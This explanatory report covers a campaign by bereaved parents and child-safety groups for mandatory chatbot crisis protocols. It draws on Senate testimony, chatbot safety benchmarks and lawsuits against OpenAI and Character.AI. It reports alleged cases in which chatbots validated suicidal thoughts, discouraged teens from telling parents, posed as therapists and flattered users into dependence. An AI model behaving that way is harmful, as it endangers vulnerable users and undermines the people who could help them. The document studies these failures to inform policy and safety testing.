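# Bereaved parents and child-safety groups campaigning for mandatory chatbot crisis protocols

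## The families, the campaign groups and the Senate hearing of September 2025

On the afternoon of 16 September 2025, three American parents blamed AI chatbots for what had happened to their teenage sons, in sworn testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Two of the boys had died by suicide, and the third had harmed himself and was living in a treatment centre. A child-safety advocate and a psychologist also testified. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it the first major hearing US lawmakers had held on chatbot safety. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), shows that the session lasted an hour and 42 minutes and that nobody from a chatbot company spoke.

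The parents belong to a campaign that formed around the first lawsuits of late 2024. Its main demand is a law that specifies what a chatbot must do when a user is in danger. The campaigners do not want to rely on voluntary safeguards, which a company can change or withdraw without breaking the law.

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline.

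### Chatbots and crisis protocols

The chatbots at issue run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are meant for many tasks, from homework to computer code. Companion chatbots can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The example that came up most at the hearing was Character.AI, a service from Character Technologies. Its users talk to "characters", which may play a friend, a celebrity or a romantic partner.

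The two kinds overlap because people do not always use a product for the purpose its maker advertises. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, counted ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone turns to it for emotional support. This definition matters legally because a law that covered only apps sold for companionship would not have covered the product that one of the three boys was using.

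Torney attributed the pull of these systems to their human-like speech, such as claims to have feelings, and to their steady agreement and follow-up questions. This agreement is usually called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong or in danger. He said national polling by his organisation found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and more than half used them regularly. Senators compared this with another figure he gave, that only 37% of parents knew their teenager was using AI. That figure comes from a separate survey, published in 2024, about AI in general, so it does not show how many parents know about companions.

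A crisis protocol is a set procedure for what a chatbot service does when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks about self-harm. It can have up to five steps. The service first has to detect suicidal ideation (thinking about or planning one's own suicide), either in a single message or in a pattern across many, and every other step depends on this. It can then refuse to supply harmful content, refer the user to a helpline, end the conversation, and alert a person, such as a parent (called parental notification) or someone in the emergency services. The later steps are more intrusive. A helpline number on the screen barely intrudes on the user, but a message to a parent reveals something the child may have told nobody else.

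### What the parents said happened

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, testified about her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, who died in February 2024 at 14. She said chatbots on Character.AI drew him into sexual role play and presented themselves as romantic partners, and even as licensed psychotherapists. He kept to his bedroom, gave up the hiking and fishing he had loved, and began to do badly at school. Garcia said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult.

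She also said that she had still not been allowed to read her son's last messages. Her lawyers had reviewed them, but Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

In March 2025 a Character.AI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a trust and safety team moderates characters both proactively and after user reports, using blocklists that it keeps expanding. This moderation governs which characters the service offers and is separate from a procedure for a user in crisis. The company, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*, so no trial has tested her account of the cause of Sewell's death.

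Matthew Raine came from Orange County, California, with his wife Maria. Their son Adam was 16 when he died in April 2025. Raine said Adam started using ChatGPT for help with homework, and over about six months it became his closest companion. The family did not know he was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or a dare gone wrong, but found long conversations with ChatGPT. Raine testified that the chatbot validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from letting his family see them, and helped him plan his suicide.

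Raine's account of the missing safeguards differs from Garcia's in a way that matters for designing a law. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) said that ChatGPT showed Adam hotline information but kept engaging with him. He also said that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages internally for self-harm, and that the company told neither the parents nor the authorities. If he is right, detection and referral worked at least some of the time, but the chatbot did not reliably refuse, the conversation did not end and nobody received an alert. His later written answers add that referrals were often missing and that Adam could get past the warnings. A statute that required only a helpline notice might have changed little in such conversations.

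Raine told the senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, which would put Adam's own mentions at a little over 200. The figure has been widely repeated. It is the family's own count, which Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, attributes to "our analysis of the chats" without explaining the method. The count presumably includes replies that urged Adam to seek help as well as replies that encouraged him, so it is better evidence of how much the conversations were about suicide than of what ChatGPT was telling him.

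The third parent, a mother of four from East Texas, testified as "Jane Doe" and spoke publicly for the first time about the suit she had filed against Character Technologies, its founders and Google in December 2024. Her son, who is autistic, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), her written statement, describes a sociable boy who within months was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and had begun to harm himself, and who attacked her when she took his phone. She later found months of conversations on the phone. In them, she alleges, chatbots exposed him to sexual content, mocked the family's faith, introduced him to self-harm and then blamed his parents for it, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

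Doe's family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media. By her account, the chatbot advised him not to show his parents what he had done to himself, which worked against the last step of any crisis protocol. When she took him to a psychologist, she recalled, she was told that this was only a chatbot. By the time of the hearing, he had been in residential care for six months.

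She said that after she sued, Character Technologies invoked its terms of service, which send disputes to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts, and cap the company's liability at $100. The company argued, she said, that her son had accepted these terms at the age of 15. Senators took the $100 for an offer of compensation, and Doe agreed when the chair described it that way, but her written statement describes it only as a contractual limit on liability. In answers her lawyers later sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), she reported that the arbitrator had found the arbitration clause unenforceable against her son and that the case was going back to court, ten months after she had filed it. Meanwhile, the company had required him to give sworn evidence while he was in the institution, against his carers' advice, and had then questioned him for no more than ten minutes.

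When the suit was filed, a Character.AI spokesperson declined to discuss it but told Michigan Public (2024) that the company had guardrails on what its chatbots could say to teenagers, including a separate model meant to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. Google stressed that it and Character.AI were different companies.

### The organisations around them

Robbie Torney spoke for Common Sense Media, a national non-profit that rates films, apps and other media for families and lobbies on children's use of technology. It says it reaches more than 150 million parents and educators. The group also tests chatbots using accounts on which testers pose as teenagers, and it bases much of its case for legislation on the chatbots' poor results.

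Two legal organisations represent Doe. The Social Media Victims Law Center, led by Matthew Bergman, is a law firm that sues technology companies for families who say a product harmed their child. The Tech Justice Law Project brings cases over harm from digital products and campaigns for stronger laws. Its lawyer Meetali Jain and Bergman both signed Doe's written answers. Garcia's answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) share wording with Doe's, including the complaint that companies leave parents to childproof their products. It seems fair to treat the policy views in those documents as partly the lawyers', but this does not weaken what either mother said about events at home.

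The Raines have set up their own organisation, the Adam Raine Foundation. The American Psychological Association, which sent its chief of psychology, Mitch Prinstein, to the hearing, is a scientific and professional organisation representing more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates. It had already asked two federal agencies to investigate chatbots falsely presented as therapists.

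### What each witness asked for

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that all five called for some form of safety testing and potentially for age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking whether a user is a minor. Their other requests differ, and some would make others unnecessary.

Raine's only request in his prepared statement was that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or, if they could not, withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. This goes much further than a crisis protocol, because a guarantee would have to cover every case and no procedure can. Under questioning he gave a more modest minimum, that a chatbot should not engage with a minor on suicide or self-harm at all. He thought this feasible because, he said, ChatGPT already shuts down conversations on some political subjects. He called parental controls "the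 very, very minimum", and added that he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son, a concern that age checks alone would not address.

Doe wanted safety testing and certification by an independent third party before a product reaches the public, clear liability for harm, and a guarantee that families can bring their claims in open court. She described a crisis protocol most fully later, after Senator Cory Booker asked in writing when a chatbot provider should step in and how parental notification should work. She said the developer should flag the risk internally, involve rescue personnel, and immediately inform any parent whose account is linked to the child's. It should not let exchanges about self-harm continue from one session to the next. She pointed out that developers already detect and block other material, such as output that might infringe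 copyright, and argued that they do so because that material carries real legal risk.

In the same answer, Doe conceded that ending a conversation abruptly could make a person in crisis feel worse. She said the product should never get into such an exchange in the first place, but that does not cover a teenager who raises the subject unprompted, to whom the chatbot must reply somehow. Torney was less concerned. Companies argue that refusing to discuss mental health might do harm, and he called that argument "false and cynical" because a responsible refusal protects the user. The two positions are closer than they sound if a responsible refusal includes handing the user over to a person. Neither witness said what the chatbot's last message before the handover should be.

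Garcia was the only parent to mention crisis protocols by name in her opening statement. She said Character.AI and Google had the technology and research to build them in, along with other safeguards and more transparency, but chose not to. Senator Katie Britt later asked each witness to name the one thing that would make a difference. Garcia asked for proper testing before release, for companies to publish what their own research shows, and for age verification strict enough to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. If Congress required such age verification, a crisis protocol for minors would matter only for those who got past the check.

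Torney gave Britt a similar answer: "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." In his written recommendations, he said companies should check ages and limit companion features for under-18s, including chats about mental health on general-purpose products. He also said companies should have to undergo safety testing and report failures openly. He called on Congress to make platforms liable when their systems harm children and to leave states free to pass their own AI laws.

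Prinstein concentrated on deception. He asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to require a clear and persistent notice that the user is talking to a machine. The first request reflects a gap in American law. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025) explains that most states restrict the title "psychologist" to people with a licence but let anyone use "therapist". At the hearing he said that chatbots should not be able to use either title. He also wanted independent testing before release, protective privacy settings by default for young users, and a ban on selling minors' data. He said less about crises. He told Senator Richard Blumenthal that the chatbot should have directed the boys to a human at the first warning signs. His written testimony calls for "clear protocols for handling disclosures of harm", but that passage is about talking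 toys and maltreated small children.

None of the witnesses specified how serious a message must be before a company alerts someone, or whom it should alert when the parents are contributing to the child's distress. A workable protocol depends on the answers to both questions, which the witnesses left to legislators.

### The senators and the absent companies

Seven senators took part, three Republicans and four Democrats, and none of them defended the industry. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the Republican chair, blamed the harm on the pursuit of profit. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat, recalled his long fight with tobacco companies and said that conduct changes when it carries a price. Blumenthal compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes whose maker blames the driver.

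Blumenthal's comparison comes from product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product or a failure to warn. Product liability also shaped the senators' response to the parents. Hawley and Durbin each spoke of a bill to let victims sue AI companies, and Hawley said the companies would not change until they had to face a jury. Liability and crisis protocols can support each other, but a right to sue applies after an injury and leaves the company to decide how to prevent another, while a protocol specifies in advance what the company must do. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota came closest to the protocol approach. She noted that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a hotline several times without effect, and asked his father what developers should do instead. She also asked whether anyone on the panel thought states should be stopped from regulating AI. Garcia and Raine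 said no, and nobody said yes.

Hawley said he had invited company representatives and asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to come or send someone. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee twice read out her office telephone number for Zuckerberg to call, and raised the possibility of a subpoena. The senators directed much of their anger at Meta, largely because of Torney's tests and a leaked internal policy on its chatbots' conversations with children, although none of the three families was suing the company.

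The companies that the families were suing responded outside the hearing. Character Technologies expressed sympathy to the families afterward, according to O'Brien's *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’* (2025). Hours before the hearing, OpenAI had announced new protections for teenagers, including an attempt to detect users under 18 and "blackout hours" that parents could set. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) also lists restrictions on conversations about suicide and self-harm among OpenAI's measures. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told O'Brien that companies commonly make a splashy announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing, and that OpenAI should stop targeting minors with ChatGPT until it could prove the product safe for them.

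The companies' absence limits what the hearing can establish. The parents spoke under oath, and much of what they described came from conversations they had read themselves. But nobody present had a reason to dispute their view of the cause, add context to the passages they quoted, or explain what a chatbot can reliably detect. A week earlier, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had begun questioning Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Snap and xAI by letter. On the day of the hearing, IAPP noted, the parents of a 13-year-old who had died by suicide filed another suit against Character.AI.

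## The argument that voluntary safeguards are not enough

Torney told the senators that neither "minor tweaks" nor "voluntary industry commitments" would solve the problem. Campaigners broadly argue that existing safeguards fail when users need them, and that companies invest too little in interrupting engagement because they profit from it. They add that companies can later weaken promises they make after a lawsuit, and that parents cannot make up for inadequate safeguards. They conclude that the law must impose a duty to act. There is good evidence that the safeguards are patchy, but much less evidence about why they are.

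### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

The campaign's best-known test was of Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Common Sense Media, working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab, used teenage test accounts to hold conversations with it about self-harm, eating disorders and other risks. Torney testified that Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations where the testers clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. He did not say how many conversations there were, so it is hard to judge how precise the figure is. The group published its results in August 2025, and Meta said it had fixed the problems. The testers still got harmful responses on 12 September, though Torney's example from that date concerned disordered eating, not suicide.

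For ChatGPT, the campaigners rely on the Raines' account of patchy helpline messages that did not end the conversation. Raine added in written answers in October 2025 that the messages eventually stopped. This is one family's account, but OpenAI had already described a similar weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued. The company said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer it should have refused to give.

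*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a 2025 RAND Corporation study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were largely consistent on questions of very high or very low risk but variable on those in between. Tests in this field date quickly, and companies have since replaced the models used in that study.

The most informative test of current models may be *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help, and 99.7% of conversations included a recommendation in the first reply. They differed in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after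 one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

A chatbot can be persistent without providing good care. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply at that stage, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2% of its replies. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in 2% of all the replies that urged it. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models through developers' interfaces, without the instructions and filters that a consumer app may add, and their simulated user had no stated age.

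*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, each with its own weighted checklist for the reply. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one step towards help in 35.3% of conversations, though in 94.5% of a sample of these conversations the model still offered some route to human help. Models scored about the same with under-18s as with adults, and did no better as the danger became more urgent.

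Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first. Its older Llama 4 Maverick ranked last, meeting 41.2% of the criteria, mainly because it often failed to recognize a crisis at all. Rein and colleagues did the work at Scale AI, in which Meta holds a large stake. Muse Spark 1.2 also wrote the longest replies, and longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria. A rough adjustment for length moves it down to seventh.

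Indirect signs of risk remain harder to detect. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 gave an appropriate reply 96.1% of the time when users stated suicidal thoughts openly, but only 51.9% of the time when they hinted at them. Chatbots can also give a helpline number alongside a bad answer. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) records a simulated conversation with a teenage girl in which Grok 4.3 supplied crisis lines while validating her suicidal thoughts.

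The campaigners' claim therefore needs updating. On this evidence, failures in late 2026 usually occur later in the conversation or when the user only hints at a crisis. Omitting a helpline after a plain disclosure is no longer the usual failure.

### What the companies have changed

In August 2025, OpenAI described its existing safeguards. It said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, that they directed suicidal users to helplines, and that separate classifiers (programs that sort text by risk) blocked some unsafe replies. Human reviewers could refer threats against other people to the police, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, citing users' privacy.

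A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. It delivered them on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and switch off some features. OpenAI said that when the system detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. Common Sense Media helped to develop the controls, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025).

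OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that an October update had cut answers falling short of the company's own standards by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health, and by 65% for suicide and self-harm. These are relative reductions in real use, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. On a set of deliberately difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, an automated grader found that compliance rose from 77% to 91%, which means 9% of answers still fell short. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, found 52% fewer undesired answers. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements, so the standard itself is somewhat uncertain.

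OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses risk that builds up gradually. ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger and use them in a later conversation. OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but again did not give the starting level. In August 2025, OpenAI floated the idea of letting adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) still described the feature in February as coming soon.

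Meta said in late August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s the following month.

Outsiders have tested only some of these safeguards. Common Sense Media retested Meta AI in September, two weeks after Meta's announcement. The fullest before-and-after test covers ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts on teenage accounts before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role play, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted,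 and some protections had got worse. That referral rate is much lower than the near-perfect rate that Nepal and colleagues found. The institute tested the consumer product across a range of mental health conditions, where a need for help may be less obvious than in a one-line statement of suicidal thoughts. So far, only OpenAI has measured how well its notes on earlier conversations work.

### Usage figures and Altman's estimate

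OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts that at 1.2 million people a week, based on about 800 million weekly users. The estimate relies on automated detection of rare conversations, and OpenAI warned that it could change significantly as its methods improved.

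Raine quoted a more alarming number to the senators, an estimate by Sam Altman that 1,500 people a week may discuss suicide with ChatGPT before taking their own lives. Altman had worked it out aloud in an interview that month, by multiplying two round figures:

15,000 suicides worldwide each week × 10% of the world's population using ChatGPT = 1,500.

Both inputs are reasonable. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* puts suicides at over 800,000 a year, or roughly 15,000 a week, and ChatGPT's 800 million users are about a tenth of humanity. Multiplying the two gives about 1,500, the number of users who would die by suicide each week if they did so at the same rate as everyone else. But users differ from the world's population in age, country and other ways. Treating the result as the number who talked to ChatGPT about suicide also assumes that all of them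 did. If one in five had, the number would be 300.

The figure is an estimate, not a count of actual people, and it cannot show that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. It assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it could not reveal a harmful or protective effect. It does support the weaker claim that some people will use a product this popular shortly before they die by suicide, though the number of users is almost enough to support that claim by itself.

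### Profit, backsliding and parents

*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025) argues that self-regulation fails whenever profit conflicts with child safety, as Torney believes it did with social media. This claim is plausible but rests mostly on inference. In an August statement, OpenAI denied that its goal was to hold people's attention. The Decoder reported on a leaked OpenAI paper from January 2025 that treated time spent with real people as competition for ChatGPT. The leaked paper is evidence about the company's ambitions, but it does not show that anyone cut a safety budget to pursue them.

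The chatbots' behaviour is ambiguous too. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in more than four-fifths of their replies after the user had declined help. A product built for engagement would do this, but a good crisis counsellor might too. Rein and colleagues found that the best model met 74.6% of the criteria for calming a crisis, while the median was 46.0%, so most developers could probably do better. But when the researchers showed a model a reply that met a criterion its own reply had missed, the model usually preferred its own. The missed criteria therefore seem to reflect a different idea of a good answer at least as much as neglect.

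The evidence that safeguards can weaken is firmer. In all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions, the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence in recommending it fell by about half. The researchers could not tell why, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had promised a particular level of persistence. In October 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health and, with new tools in place, would relax the restrictions in most cases. OpenAI did, however, deliver its parental controls on schedule. The campaigners' argument still holds, because a voluntary safeguard can change with the next release whether or not anyone intends to weaken it.

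Raine pointed out that ChatGPT had no parental controls when Adam began using it. Torney compared relying on such controls to selling cigarettes with parental controls but leaving the nicotine in. He added that many families lack the time or technical knowledge to police a chatbot.

The controls OpenAI then introduced have clear limits. Thurrott reported that a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is notified, and that parents cannot read the conversations. Raine quotes a Washington Post columnist who got around the controls within minutes. A year later, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI promises notifications only "in limited high-risk situations",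 but a parent who links an account out of sudden worry would presumably expect an alert.

The institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it tests, and its parent organisation helped design these controls. Neither tie would obviously make it harsher on OpenAI, though Common Sense Media's lobbying for chatbot laws might.

### The case against compulsory intervention

Raine thinks chatbots should not discuss self-harm with minors at all. He sees no benefit in these conversations and thinks they replace talking to people who could intervene.

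Many clinicians and researchers disagree about how a chatbot should respond once a teenager mentions suicide. Rein and colleagues argue that it should not refuse to engage, but should recognise the user's distress, help to calm it and guide them towards a person. They cite earlier work suggesting that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. Scripted helpline referrals have a related weakness. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis-line details while searching online about suicide go on to call, and that people with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to accept help. If the protocol ends with a phone number, or the chatbot stops responding, many of them may be left with no one to help them.

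*DistressBench* shows how badly a provider's safeguards can fail. One model, as its provider served it, returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which a user's distress was escalating, but 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewarded refusals would have counted every empty response as a success.

Belanger (2025) reported in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* that adult users also reacted angrily to the safeguards OpenAI introduced after the Raines' suit.

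Then there are false alarms, which become hard to avoid when the thing one is looking for is rare. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote to its October figures. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 150, show explicit signs of suicidal planning. (That is OpenAI's share for users of all ages; the error rates that follow are invented.) A detector catches 90% of the 150 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

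- correct alerts: 90% of 150 = 135
- false alerts: 1% of 99,850 = about 999
- share of alerts that are correct: 135 ÷ 1,134 = about 12%

About seven in eight alerts from a detector that sounds very accurate would be wrong. The 999 teenagers wrongly flagged might include some who were sad about a break-up, or were writing a story or an essay on *Hamlet*. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.1% of teenagers not at risk, but catch only 60% of those who are. It would produce 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, and miss 60 at-risk teenagers instead of 15.

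How much false alarms matter depends on what an alert does. Showing 999 teenagers a needless helpline number does little harm, but 999 needless messages to parents might teach other teenagers to keep quiet. Human review, which OpenAI uses before it contacts parents, should remove many of the errors, but it means strangers read a child's conversation. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) records that OpenAI expects occasional false alarms and prefers them to silence. The campaigners would also prefer false alarms, since a child whose crisis is missed may die.

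The campaigners' fuller answer is that chatbots are unfit for these conversations, a view that underlies Torney's defence of responsible refusals. Torney testified that chatbots cannot tell creative expression from genuine distress. That is a fair reason not to trust them as counsellors, but also to expect that a compulsory detector would flag a lot of fiction.

Neither side has the evidence to settle the dispute. The tests show how chatbots reply to simulated users, but nobody has yet shown which replies lead real users to seek help. Research on referrals that people ignore comes largely from studies of search engines and hospitals. Companies could supply some of the missing evidence, but Torney complained that they do not disclose how often their filters err or whether young people act on the warnings they see.

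### What a legal duty would add

A law that only required a helpline referral after an explicit disclosure would mandate what current models already do almost every time. Requiring the chatbot to end the conversation would impose a response that many clinicians think is harmful. The case looks stronger for a legal duty to check whether safeguards work and keep them working after updates, because this is where voluntary safeguards are weakest.

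Outside testers depend on the companies to tolerate their work. OpenAI's policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", according to Torney, and Meta's terms forbid users from overriding its safety filters. He described OpenAI as highly cooperative in practice, and Meta and Character.AI as much less so. He wants Congress to protect good-faith testers and to require published error rates and independent audits, much as carmakers must submit to crash tests run by others.

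Some critics of regulation accept part of this argument. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and broad content restrictions. Ambrose prefers parental controls and industry standards, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws. But Ambrose also says policymakers should address children's conversations about suicidal thoughts, so the disagreement with Common Sense Media on this point is mostly about how much else the law should contain.

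## The lawsuits against OpenAI from November 2025

Many of the people suing OpenAI want a judge to order better safeguards as well as award damages. If they succeed, parts of a crisis protocol could become compulsory for ChatGPT without a new law. They first have to show that OpenAI is legally responsible for the harm, which is harder than showing that ChatGPT responded badly.

### The Garcia and Raine suits

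Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her lawyers call this the first wrongful-death suit in the country against an AI company. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's free-speech protection covered its chatbots' output. The judge rejected that argument and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The January 2026 settlement, which also covered other families, ended the case.

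Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in San Francisco. They also sued Sam Altman and unidentified employees and investors. They had amended the complaint by 22 October, when MLex reported the new version in *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide* (2025).

Much of the amended case concerns the rules ChatGPT followed when a user mentioned self-harm. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT launched in 2022 with instructions to refuse questions about self-harm outright. They say OpenAI replaced that rule on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. The new instructions were to give users space to feel heard, not to change the subject or leave the conversation, and not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, the Raines say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited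 content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

The Raines see these changes as a decision to put engagement ahead of safety. The timing of Adam's increased use fits that view, but his use might also have risen because his condition was getting worse. An instruction to hear people out is also close to what Rein and colleagues recommend for someone in distress. But on the Raines' account, the rest of that advice, which is to guide the person towards human help, seems to be missing. A jury might accept that OpenAI had good reasons to drop the flat refusal and still find that it didn't replace it with anything adequate.

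### The seven suits of 6 November 2025

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman on a single day, in state courts in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Parents brought three and a widow, Kate Fox, brought a fourth, each after a death by suicide. The other three plaintiffs are suing over their own experiences. A press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) gives each user's age and place of residence.

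| Case | ChatGPT user | Home | Alleged harm | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Texas | Death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Georgia | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26 | Florida | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Fox | Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Oregon | Death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Wisconsin | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
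| Madden | Hannah Madden, 32 | North Carolina | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48 | Ontario, Canada | Delusions | Los Angeles |

The Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* lists involuntary commitment, debt and damaged professional reputations among the survivors' losses. Brooks says he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool for more than two years before it drew him into delusions.

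The central allegation, according to Ortutay's *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025), is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. In a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers set out the shared case, blaming a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, persistent attempts to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. They date all the harm to April 2025 or later, about eleven months after GPT-4o came out. The plaintiffs will therefore have to connect hurried testing in the spring of 2024 with the model's behaviour a year later.

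The petition gives the same sequence for every death, including Adam Raine's: "AI-related delusional disorder", suicidal ideation, then death. That disorder is not a recognised diagnosis. As The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cautioned in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the petition is a partisan document, and its uniform wording is probably partly due to the lawyers' need to show that the cases belonged together.

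Six of the seven users in the lawsuits were adults, although the campaign focuses on children. Daniel Weiss of Common Sense Media, which was not involved in the suits, responded by calling for proper safeguards for young people. Age assurance and parental notification would not have helped Zane Shamblin or Joe Ceccanti, who were both adults. Bergman, whose firm helped bring the cases, said OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to entangle users emotionally whatever their age. If he is right, a protocol that applied only to minors would miss most of the users in these cases.

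### What the plaintiffs have to prove

News reports listed wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence among the claims. All are civil claims, so the plaintiffs need only show that their account is more likely true than not. A win would bring damages or a court order, not a criminal conviction.

A wrongful death claim lets close relatives recover damages for their own loss. They must show that someone's wrongful act or neglect caused the death, so the claim depends on proving one of the other claims. The Raines have added a survival action, which pursues the claim Adam could have brought had he lived.

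Negligence requires a duty to take reasonable care, a failure to take it, and resulting harm. OpenAI can dispute the duty because American law does not usually require people to rescue strangers. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI had a duty because its product created or worsened the danger. OpenAI has already contested a similar duty in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A suicide case is somewhat different because the person in danger is the one using the product.

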